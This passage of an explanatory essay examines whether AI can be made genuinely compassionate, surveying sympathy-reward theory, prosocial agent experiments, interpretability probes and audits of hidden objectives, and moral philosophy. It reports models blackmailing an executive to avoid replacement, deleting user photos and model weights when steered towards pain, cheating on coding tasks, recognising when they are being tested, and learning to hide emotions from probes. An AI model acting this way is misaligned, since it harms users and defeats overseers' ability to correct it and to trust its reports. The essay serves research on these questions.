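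She also has to decide whether to keep correcting the labels, a problem Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. If the AI keeps learning from whatever produces its labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what she meant. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will change until the old labels no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but, if forced to choose, would mostly keep updating, as people do.

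### Does modelling people bring care with it?

Kaj Sotala has proposed a simpler mechanism for caring about others, which he calls the preference fulfilment hypothesis. He notes that people simulate one another all the time. Two people picking up a table know without speaking who should take which end, and a shopper knows how others would react if he undressed in the aisle. Sotala thinks caring about someone takes only one more component, which makes us value the simulated person getting what she wants. He has no particular interest in ball-jointed dolls, but the thought of a friend enjoying her collection pleases him because his simulation of her is enjoying it. If she lost interest, he would want to know so that he could wish for something else on her behalf.

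Sotala expects ordinary progress in AI to supply most of what kindness needs, because an AI must simulate people to follow instructions well. His goal differs slightly from Byrnes's sympathy reward in that he wants the agent to care about people's preferences, and not only their pleasure. Such an agent has a reason to let the mourner grieve.

Byrnes replied that the extra component is the whole difficulty, as it is for any value that an AI understands but doesn't hold. He thought that GPT-3 probably represented people's preferences better than a toddler does, yet people still didn't know what reward function to write. Sotala's own example of a servant who hates his master supports Byrnes, since the servant carefully simulates the master's wishes to avoid punishment. Sotala answered that language had been much easier for machines than almost anyone expected, and that caring might turn out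 to need only a small change to the reward. He offered this as a place to look for a solution.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes disputes the related idea that empathy arises automatically because "I am happy" resembles "someone else is happy". He argues that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains often attach quite different feelings to somewhat similar things. Any concern that did arise this way would soon fade as the brain learned the difference, as in the hidden spider example, unless another person's happiness brought a reward of its own.

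Other readers of Sotala's proposal worried about an AI much stronger than everyone else. Many different motives lead to considerate behaviour among equals, but such an AI could fulfil people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy, or could stop those preferences from ever changing. Sotala said that true niceness respects people's wish to go on developing, and that the kindest person we know might stay kind if she became superintelligent. He admitted that he had no strong reason to expect training to produce this kind of niceness automatically. Another reader gave the example of cat lovers, who also feel for mice and, with better technology, might give their cats artificial mice that feel nothing. An AI that empathised with us but also had other values might make stranger compromises on our behalf.

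### Seeing a need and sharing it

Simple simulations have tested whether an agent that can see another's need will help. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, borrowed their set-up from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can reach food and can eat it or pass it on. The other, the Partner, can't reach any. The Possessor earns reward by reducing its drive, a number that grows as its energy moves away from a set level. In some versions it could also observe the Partner's energy. In others, the researchers coupled the two by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

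D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

In the simplest version, an agent's drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3, when it is low. A hungry Partner adds about half that, 1.5, to the drive of a coupled Possessor. An uncoupled Possessor's drive doesn't depend on the Partner's hunger, so its best move is always to eat, because passing the food could leave the Possessor itself hungry.

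In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor and infer the Partner's state from an outward expression. It learned to read expressions by studying its own, which worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in the same way. A run ended when either agent's energy strayed too far from its set level, and the researchers did 20 runs of each kind. Possessors that only observed the Partner's need kept both agents going for about 350 steps on average. A Partner that starts at the set level and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so these Possessors evidently did little to help. Coupled Possessors averaged 2,147 steps, and those with both coupling and observation averaged between 2,625 and 2,812.

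Coupled Possessors that had never learned to read expressions still averaged 1,628 steps, though the results varied widely. Yoshida and Man can't yet explain this, but it suggests that an agent can keep its partner alive without knowing much about how the partner feels.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, got a similar result from an agent that plans by predicting only its own internal state. Access to the partner's state made no difference until the partner's distress fed into the agent's own. Helping stopped when Sanyal removed this coupling or attached it to the wrong partner. When the agents used up energy faster, even the coupling didn't guarantee a rescue. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy or altruism.

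*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an apparent exception, a simulated agent that tries only to keep as many future paths open as it can. In a world with a "pet", the agent gives up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more, though nobody told it to care about the pet. But it does this when its representation of the world's states includes the pet's state. The pet's freedom then seems to count towards the total that the agent is trying to increase, which is in effect a coupling.

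These experiments separate recognising a need from being moved by it, and they are evidence against the hope that recognition will produce concern. That result was hard to avoid, though, because the researchers wrote the concern into the drive by hand. The experiments also leave out most of what makes the care machine's task hard. The simulation defines hunger, so nobody has to find and label the concept. The Partner never hides its state, and it expresses hunger exactly as the Possessor does, which no machine can assume of a human patient.

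### Smashing the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiment on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent moves around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vats next to it. If it steps into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends, and it can use that experience to judge how a trapped person is faring. Its reward also includes a term for improving the other person's situation and a penalty for lasting damage.

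The table shows how often agents freed the trapped person.

| Position of the trapped person | Reward for the goal only | With both added terms |
|---|---|---|
| On the shortest route to the goal | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Off the route | 0% | 99.8% |
| Off the route, beside an empty vat | 3.5% | 99.7% |

In the first layout, an agent with no concern for anyone freed the person almost every time, because the vat was in its way. When the agent had a penalty for damage but no term for the other person, it freed them only 0.3% of the time in that layout. Moving the person off the route showed which agents freed the person to help them and which did so only because the vat was in their way. The same test should work for more complicated machines. In the last layout, the agent with both the damage penalty and the term for the other person walked further to avoid breaking the empty vat.

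Here too the researchers supplied the concern, and the agent can judge the other's situation only because both can suffer the same misfortune. A care machine can't experience the woman's illness to find out what it is like.

### Overlap between self and other

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) worked with real language models. They took their idea from studies which found that the brains of extreme altruists respond unusually similarly to their own distress and to other people's. They gave a model pairs of sentences. In one sentence the model planned to steal something and had to recommend a room to itself, and in the other a burglar called Bob had the plan and needed the recommendation. Fine-tuning then reduced the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two sentences.

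In the test, the model and Bob both want to steal the same valuable object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Naming the wrong room counts as deception. The rate of deception fell from 73.6% to about 17% in a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, from 100% to about 9% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to about 3% in one with 78 billion. Asking the original models to be honest had almost no effect. In another story, about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob, but the smallest still deceived him 99.7% of the time. All three could still usually say where Bob believed an object was, so they hadn't simply confused him with themselves.

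The training thus changed how existing models behaved in stories it hadn't covered. But it made them honest with a rival thief, and nobody in the stories was suffering. A model that handles Bob's question as it would its own will tell him the truth whether or not it wishes him well. Overlap could even get in the way of care if a machine assumed that the woman wanted whatever it would want in her place. Byrnes describes the same mistake in people whose sympathy leads them to put others in situations they would enjoy themselves.

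Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for networks that represent their own distress and a partner's with the same units, without having been directly trained to do so. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Wyrick trained small networks, in 50 configurations, to choose moves in a game where Frog and Toad must both keep going for either to advance. Some units became more active whenever either character ran out of energy. The networks had learned from about six million positions, each labelled with the best move, which in some positions was to help. A network can learn to represent both characters' distress with the same units without wanting to relieve either's.

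### How built-in sympathy goes wrong

Even if programmers overcome all these difficulties and give the care machine a working sympathy reward, Byrnes expects the reward to misfire in several ways, because it does in people.

The simplest way for the machine to avoid the penalty is to look away. Suppose it loses 1 point for every hour it thinks about the woman's pain. Comforting her would lose it 0.3 points and end the pain, while turning its attention to the laundry would lose it 0.1 and end the thought. If sympathy is its only source of reward, the machine scores higher by turning to the laundry. It can escape her distress by shifting its attention, much as participants in Batson's experiment could escape Elaine's by leaving.

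People can avoid the distress of another's suffering by looking away, but also by ceasing to see the sufferer as a person, coming to regard her as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuading themselves that she is fine. Byrnes thinks motivated reasoning leads people to do all of these, and that the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His answers include love, anxiety that keeps bringing the mind back to the problem, and the pleasure of thinking of oneself as compassionate. Programmers could prevent some of this avoidance in a machine by fixing its friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend", which Byrnes favours, and by rewarding it for attending to people. It would be harder to stop the machine from convincing itself that the sufferer was fine.

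An AI can also sympathize with the wrong things. It might feel no more for people than most people feel for bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes counts Blake Lemoine's efforts to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot, as a real case of misplaced sympathy. Byrnes's instinct is to tune an AI to care about people and let animals benefit through people's concern for them. The AI would then not care directly about foxes and farm animals, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted a model to do, and those animals would do badly wherever people were indifferent to them.

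Even identifying the candidates for sympathy is difficult. Kuhn and Pang (2026) point out in *Artificial Empathy* that any random physical event could in principle be the work of an agent. They propose that an AI compare what it observes with its own ways of acting, and treat as agents the parts of the world it can predict on that basis. They describe their work as first steps. This method would presumably find beings that act somewhat like the AI, but these may not be the beings that can suffer.

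If the machine wants the woman to feel good, it also has some reason to give her more painkiller than her doctor approved, or to slip an antidepressant into her tea against her wishes. Byrnes thinks that sympathy pushes people toward such acts too, but that other motives usually outweigh it. A superintelligent AI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The result would resemble Loosemore's dopamine drip, except that the AI would be acting on what its sympathy made it want rather than on a misread instruction.

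Sympathy can lead a machine to favour the patient in front of it over one down the corridor, or a patient's comfort tonight over her recovery. In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom uses cases like these to argue that empathy is "a poor guide" for anyone who wants to do good. Byrnes agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice, including that people should be more impartial. But he thinks sympathy reward also supplies much of the motivation for the reasoned compassion Bloom recommends, because it is a large part of why moral principles about suffering seem appealing.

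### Approval as a counterweight

Byrnes relies on a second drive, approval reward, to restrain the first. It comes from the same circuit, when the other person is thinking about us. A friend's pleasure at something we have done brings reward, and her disappointment brings punishment. Imagined reactions count too, so people feel pride and shame when they are alone and absorb the norms of those they admire. Someone might want an unhappy friend to take a pill but would never put it in his drink, because she would be ashamed to be a person who did that.

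A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's essay on approval reward, objected that this drive could keep people enforcing a norm, but some other motive must have got them started. Byrnes answered with a two-step account in which social patterns first arise from nonsocial causes. An AI's programmers would have to provide for that first step too.

Byrnes presents larger doubts of his own in the 2026 essay as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people behave well because there is always some chance of getting caught. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out. A superintelligent AI could make plans that were practically impossible to discover. If it craved admiration, it could also brainwash people into adoring it.

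The optimist replies that people also want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also finds that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He thinks he cares about being honest and correct. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

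The pessimist also fears that an AI that respected social norms might still act on its wish for bliss eventually, by gradually shifting the norms until they permitted the heroin drips. The optimist answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. An extremely strong sympathy reward would make the AI pursue bliss ruthlessly, and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some range in between should work. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't know where the range lies.

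Approval may also teach the wrong thing. If an AI learns from a particular person's approval, every rewarded act wins that approval, but not every one is honest or kind. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns honesty, which is close to what happened to the care machine that wanted good reviews. He would therefore rather have an AI's pride grow out of something it already enjoys. He traces his own scruples about honesty to a dislike of being confused, and would try to build an AI that also disliked confusion and shared what it worked out. He writes of the plan that depends on this, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though the alternatives seem even worse to him.

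He suggests that pride in being compassionate has a similar origin. Everyone learns from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, so they come to admire the trait and want it in themselves. A powerful AI might never need anyone's compassion, in which case its own experience would not teach it to admire the trait.

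## Evidence of a motive inside a trained model

A developer who builds sympathy into a machine, or hopes that training has produced it, can't tell from behaviour alone whether it is there. But a trained network is easier to study than a person in one respect, because researchers can read every number inside it and change any of them while it runs. Batson's group could decide whether a woman was free to leave, but couldn't remove her awareness of Elaine's pain to see whether she would still help.

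Good evidence that the care machine was compassionate would show that an internal representation of the woman's suffering caused it to help her. It would also show that the machine kept helping when an easier substitute was available, such as the microphone switch, and that its help didn't depend on expecting anyone's approval.

### Finding a direction and testing it

For every token a language model reads or writes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space these numbers define.

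1. They run the model on texts that involve the concept and on similar texts that don't, and record the activations at one layer.
2. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the direction.
3. On new text, they measure how far the activations point that way. A measure of this kind is a probe.
4. To test for a causal role, they add some of the direction while the model is writing, which they call steering, or remove whatever activity lies along it, which they call ablation.

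Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the activations average (4, 3) for texts about someone in pain and (1, −1) for the others, the difference is (3, 4). Scaling it to a length of 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). New activations of (2, 1) give a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding three units of the direction produces (3.8, 3.4) and a reading of 5. Removing the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a reading of 0.

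A probe shows only that the model has the information. If ablating that information stops a behaviour, and removing a random direction doesn't, the model was probably relying on it. Probes and interventions can identify different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared them in 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. In 59, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed it.

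In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used the method to produce persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a written description of the trait, and developers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait or to steer a model towards or away from it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied the procedure to altruism. In the dictator game, steering raised a model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55. But the vector doesn't simply increase or decrease an altruistic motive, because strong steering in the opposite direction also raised the model's offers, and at high strengths its stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice.

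A direction also depends on everything that differs between the two groups of texts. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for a willingness to abandon a task to help someone in distress. One group of texts came from models told to put human wellbeing first, and the other from models told to put efficiency first. Probes trained on these texts separated the groups almost perfectly in three small models. Yet Cadile suspects that one of the probes measured "absence of task focus" rather than empathy, in which case it might also give a high score to text that neglects the task without helping anyone.

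### Recognising someone's distress

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without naming the emotion. To find each direction, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

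These directions respond to what a message means, even when its tone suggests otherwise. In one test, a user writes that he feels great because Tylenol, a painkiller, has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, activity along the "terrified" direction rose. A care machine would need to make a similar inference on the silent night.

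Claude also has one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other party's. It can therefore represent a user's grief separately from the tone of its own reply. But it uses the same directions for any pair of characters, and they seem to come largely from pretraining. Suffering changes how people write, and how those around them write, so a network needs to represent it to predict text, and would need the same representation to write a torturer's lines.

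Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, asked whether models represent a user's pain in the same way as harm to themselves. They found a direction for pain in 25 open models and measured it in 420 short conversations. The average reading, in standard deviations from the model's own average, was +0.43 for insults and other harm aimed at the model, −0.35 for ordinary conversation, and −0.60 for a user's suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion, however, gave higher readings for the user's suffering than for harm to the model.

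These models represented the user's distress, but didn't show the faint version of that pain that Byrnes's theory predicts in people. This is stronger evidence against shared feeling than against compassion. However, the researchers took their readings just before the model replied, so the result might also be explained by the direction tracking the pain of whoever speaks next.

Another experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues is discouraging for the idea that an AI needs some stand-in for suffering of its own. They fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they had experiences, then steered them towards pain and let them choose between buttons. The models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when they got nothing in return.

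### From recognising distress to helping

Internal emotional states can change what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues put an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and it did so 22% of the time. Steering the model towards desperation raised the rate to 72%, and steering it towards calm lowered the rate to zero.

The direction closest to compassion in their main experiments is "loving". Activity along it rises just before Claude replies, whether the user has lost a job, insulted Claude's last answer or put his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. But the direction seems to represent warmth, which can serve a person's interests or merely please him. For example, one user believes that his paintings predict disasters and is now afraid to paint them. Claude normally suggests that he is noticing coincidences, and that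 he could test the idea by sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the loving direction strengthened, Claude told him that his art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding". Someone who wanted his fear to end for his sake would be unlikely to say that.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for what makes a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, generous in the dictator game. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They told the model to be generous or selfish, compared its features in the two conditions, and then copied feature values from one condition into the other. Copying values from the selfish condition for features associated with deliberate reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared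 with 0.6 points for randomly chosen features.

Features linked to strategy, which promote words such as "equal", "split" and "zero", had a large effect on giving, while features linked to sentiment, which promote words such as "sad" and "hate", had little effect. The model's generosity therefore looks more like a policy of fair division than a response to feeling, which would make it more like the dutiful nurse. But the recipient in a dictator game is anonymous and in no particular need, so the model had no suffering to respond to.

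Sadness can also increase giving. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave more in the dictator game after researchers induced sadness in them, with less consistent effects in other models. Cialdini once explained human helping in a similar way. A care machine that helped more when its "sad" direction was active might be responding to the woman, or it might just give more when sad.

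Other researchers have steered models towards more empathetic replies, with limited success. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found a direction for emotional warmth in each of three models. Adding it raised an automated warmth score by 26%, 8% and 4% of the gap between replies to emotional messages and replies to neutral ones. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, found that steering models to ask more questions made them acknowledge feelings less. Both studies scored the wording of replies, which can become more sympathetic without any change in what the model is trying to achieve.

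### Distress, cost and a change of label

The experiments most like Batson's concern how models treat other AI agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a task and then showed it messages from another agent stuck on a proof. Claude could continue its task or abandon it to help. It continued when the messages expressed moderate distress or none, and nearly always helped when they expressed high distress.

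In another experiment, Claude could step in to stop one agent from abusing another, but only by leaving other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. These figures exclude half of the abusive conversations, in which the number left unreviewed had no such effect. Sensitivity to both distress and the number of unreviewed conversations is what we would expect from a concern that competes with other aims.

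The researchers then changed the name of the agent in need. In a resource-sharing task, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when that model was labelled Claude Opus 4.8, but with Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when that model was labelled GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual identity made no significant difference. People also favour their own group, so partiality doesn't rule out compassion, but it shows that Claude's help depended on something besides the recipient's need. Cassel and colleagues report no strong evidence that concern for the recipient caused any of the help.

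The experiment also made helping more burdensome without offering Claude a substitute, such as a way to mute the struggling agent's messages. It therefore couldn't show whether Claude wanted the agent's distress to end or only wanted the complaints to stop.

### What models say about their reasons

Claude rarely mentioned the label when it explained these choices. When the other agent was labelled a Claude model, Claude said in 76% of sessions that sharing maximised efficiency. When the label named a different model, Claude said in 87% of sessions that it had to focus on its own task.

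Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes testing this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same, something other than the written reasoning probably produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for contradictions, such as a model justifying the same answer to two opposite questions. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

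Values can shape an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values had affected the result. Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more often on impossible coding tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text.

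If the care machine wrote "she is in pain, so I should go to her", this would be only weak evidence of compassion, because training rewards sentences like that. The developer would learn more if the machine wrote that the overseer might be watching, because she would have had no reason to train it to write that.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test how well they detect motives by planting one in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained an objective into a model and had teams look for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, followed with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

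With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many openings for the target to continue. Tools for looking inside the network helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour were easier to expose.

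One of the hidden behaviours concerned animal welfare, and the investigator identified it in 60 of 64 attempts just by talking to the models. But it only had to identify what the models did, not why they did it. A harder benchmark would contain pairs of models that treat animals equally well, one trained to care about the animals and the other to please a reviewer. If investigators could tell these apart, their conclusions about an ordinary model's motives would be more credible.

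Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into readable English. The abstract of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that investigators with this tool did better than others at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the translations showed Claude registering that it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. This finding is directly relevant to the approval-seeking machine. The translations can contain false statements, so a developer would need to confirm them in other ways.

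### A test for the care machine

The developer could combine ablation with the kind of substitute Batson used if she has found reliable directions for the woman's pain and for the overseer's judgement.

| What the developer does | Machine that wants her pain to end | Machine that wants quiet | Machine that wants approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes its representation of her pain | Stops helping | May stop, if it uses her pain to predict crying | May stop, if it uses her pain to predict reviews |
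| Offers the microphone switch | Still comforts her | Uses the switch | Uses the switch, if the overseer judges by the recordings |
| Removes its representation of the overseer's judgement | Still comforts her | Still comforts her | Stops helping |

The first row isn't enough by itself to identify compassion, because a machine may need to know about her pain to get something else. Only the machine that wants her pain to end is sure to stop in the first row and carry on in the other two.

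None of the studies described here has run all three tests on a model. They show that models represent other people's distress and that emotional states inside a model can change its behaviour, but not that a representation of someone's suffering causes any model to help. Nor has any of them tested whether that link would hold if an easier substitute were available. The third test, which concerns approval, is feasible, because suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader changed its behaviour in training, but nobody has reported doing this while the model comforts someone.

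A machine acting from duty would also pass. It would use its knowledge of her pain to decide that its duty applied, ignore the switch, and carry on without an overseer. To separate duty from compassion, the developer would also have to remove the machine's representation of the rule, but duty and concern may not lie along separate directions in the model.

### Training against the probe

A developer with a good probe for compassion might train on it, by rewarding the machine whenever the reading was high. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a similar approach, training a model not to express negative emotions, may leave the emotions in place and teach the model to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. The commentary on Anthropic's translation tool likewise warns that rewarding harmless-looking translations would encourage models "to satisfy the reader".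 Both warnings are arguments rather than experimental results.

In the example with two numbers, moving the activations from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) reduces the pain reading to zero but leaves activity along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), at 1. A network that learned to carry the same information along that second direction could keep using that information while the probe detected nothing. Similarly, training could raise a compassion reading without changing the machine's motive.

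The safest course is to keep the probe out of training and use it only as a check. Even then, a developer who keeps trying new models until one passes is selecting for models that pass. Byrnes's sympathy reward can't keep the probe out of training, because it trains the AI on a reading of its thoughts. If the machine could lower the penalty by changing how it represents the woman's pain, that would be an internal version of the microphone switch. The developer would need a second probe, made from different texts and never used in training, to check whether the machine still knew when she was suffering.

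## Whether the motive matters when the behaviour is right

Finding out why a machine helps takes so much work that a developer might reasonably ask whether she needs to know. If a patient gets her painkiller every night, the machine's reasons may not matter in practice. People who disagree usually argue that a good deed done for the wrong reason earns no moral credit, that compassion without feeling is empty, or that the motive determines what the machine will do when its circumstances change. Each argument has different opponents, and not all three depend on whether machines can feel.

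### Credit for doing the right thing

Immanuel Kant, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant gives him no moral credit for it. The care machine that acts to get good reviews is in the same position.

In another example, Kant considers people so sympathetic by nature that they enjoy making others happy, with no thought of vanity or gain. He thinks they deserve praise and encouragement, but that their actions have no true moral worth. He then imagines that such a man is so deep in grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, but he still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help now has moral worth for the first time. He would therefore rank the dutiful nurse above the compassionate one.

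Barbara Herman gave a good reason for taking this seriously in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981). A sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and goes to help, but the load is a stolen artwork. Sympathy responds to the struggle whether or not it ought to succeed. A machine that forced bliss on people out of sympathy would make a similar mistake.

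Duty as a motive has its own problem, which Michael Stocker described in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976). A man recovering in hospital is delighted that his friend Smith has visited him again, until he realises that Smith came because he thought it his duty. The patient then loses something he valued in the visit, although Smith's behaviour was the same.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people deserve credit for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't act from a sense of duty. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly gives Huck credit because he acts out of a recognition that Jim is a person, which is a large part of why helping him is right.

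Comforting the woman is right mainly because she is in pain. A machine that comforts her for that reason seems to pass Arpaly's test, while machines that do so to get quiet or approval don't, even if all three have behaved identically.

### Can a machine act for a moral reason?

Carissa Véliz thinks that no machine without feelings could be a moral agent. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she imagines creatures that act exactly as we do, giving to charity or betraying their friends, but have no experiences. She argues that these creatures couldn't be moral agents either, and that algorithms resemble them.

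Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. The robot has no desire to relieve the person's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, if we ask a moral zombie that has never felt pain to stop standing on our foot because it hurts, it is unclear whether the zombie moves for that reason. When people consider an action, they imagine the pain or pleasure it might cause, and remembering their own helps to motivate them. They need some experience of pain and pleasure, but they needn't have had the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. For an AI that feels nothing, Véliz writes, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

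Some of her supporting claims don't fit today's language models well. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm can't assess the purpose it serves. Current models often change their answers when a user gives them a good argument, and refuse tasks that they describe as harmful. She also warned that a programmer who wanted a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, which would stop it from vaccinating children. A current model can explain why vaccinating a child is justified even if the child cries.

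Véliz's main claim, that understanding pain takes experience of it, doesn't depend on these examples, but one of her own arguments raises a difficulty for it. To show that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, she points to psychopaths, who may be very intelligent but feel no remorse or sympathy. Psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so they know from experience what it is to be hurt, yet they lack concern for other people's pain. Véliz can answer that experience is necessary but not sufficient. Still, the case suggests that morality depends largely on concern for others, and she needs a further argument that this concern can't exist without experience.

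In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argued that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether out of duty or in the hope of being paid. He thought the motive should affect our view of the rescuer but not of the deed. On this view, the woman can accept her painkiller from any of the three machines without asking which deserves praise.

Véliz's interest in moral agency is largely practical. If people treat algorithms as moral agents, she argues, they will blame the algorithms when something goes wrong, rather than those who designed and sold them. Locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. Her point about blame seems right even if she is wrong about machine motives. If a manufacturer sold a care machine without checking what it did with the microphone switch, the manufacturer should answer for the result, even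 if the machine's motives were kind.

### Whether compassion needs feeling

Someone who doesn't care about moral credit may still want a carer who feels something. The psychologist Anat Perry argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that part of the value of empathy comes from what people give up to offer it. People have limited time and emotional energy, so when a friend spends an evening listening to us, we learn that we matter to her. An AI can produce the same sentences for millions of people at once without giving anything up.

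Perry's argument combines having a feeling with making a sacrifice, but either can occur without the other. A machine with feelings and unlimited time would give up nothing by listening, while one without feelings might have to leave one patient to sit with another. That choice would show the woman which patient the machine gave priority, though perhaps that is not what she hoped to learn.

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2022) makes the stronger claim that no technical improvement will give an AI the emotional engagement that clinical empathy requires, even if the AI becomes good at recognising what patients feel. Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, has long argued that a doctor's emotions direct what the doctor notices. A doctor who is moved by a patient's fear notices a hesitation that a detached colleague would miss, and asks about it.

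A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, can accept nearly all of this. If being moved consists of having one's attention drawn to someone's suffering and held there, finding it hard to carry on with other things, and wanting the suffering to end, then a machine with states that did the same things would be moved. Halpern's account makes this reply easier by explaining what the emotion is for. An engineer could try to build a machine that notices the hesitation and asks about it.

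The critic can answer that the machine would still have no experience, and that the experience is what she meant by compassion. No test of behaviour would settle this, and looking inside the network might not either, because the two sides could agree about every mechanism and still disagree about whether the machine felt anything. But they would then be disagreeing about what the machine is rather than how well it looks after people. Montemayor and his colleagues need the emotion to affect care, and a machine might in principle have, in another form, anything that affects care.

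### How people rate compassion from an AI

Experiments on how people respond to an AI's sympathy appear to conflict. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which a total of 556 people read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, along with replies written by an AI or a person. The readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. They still favoured the AI's replies when the researchers revealed who had written each one.

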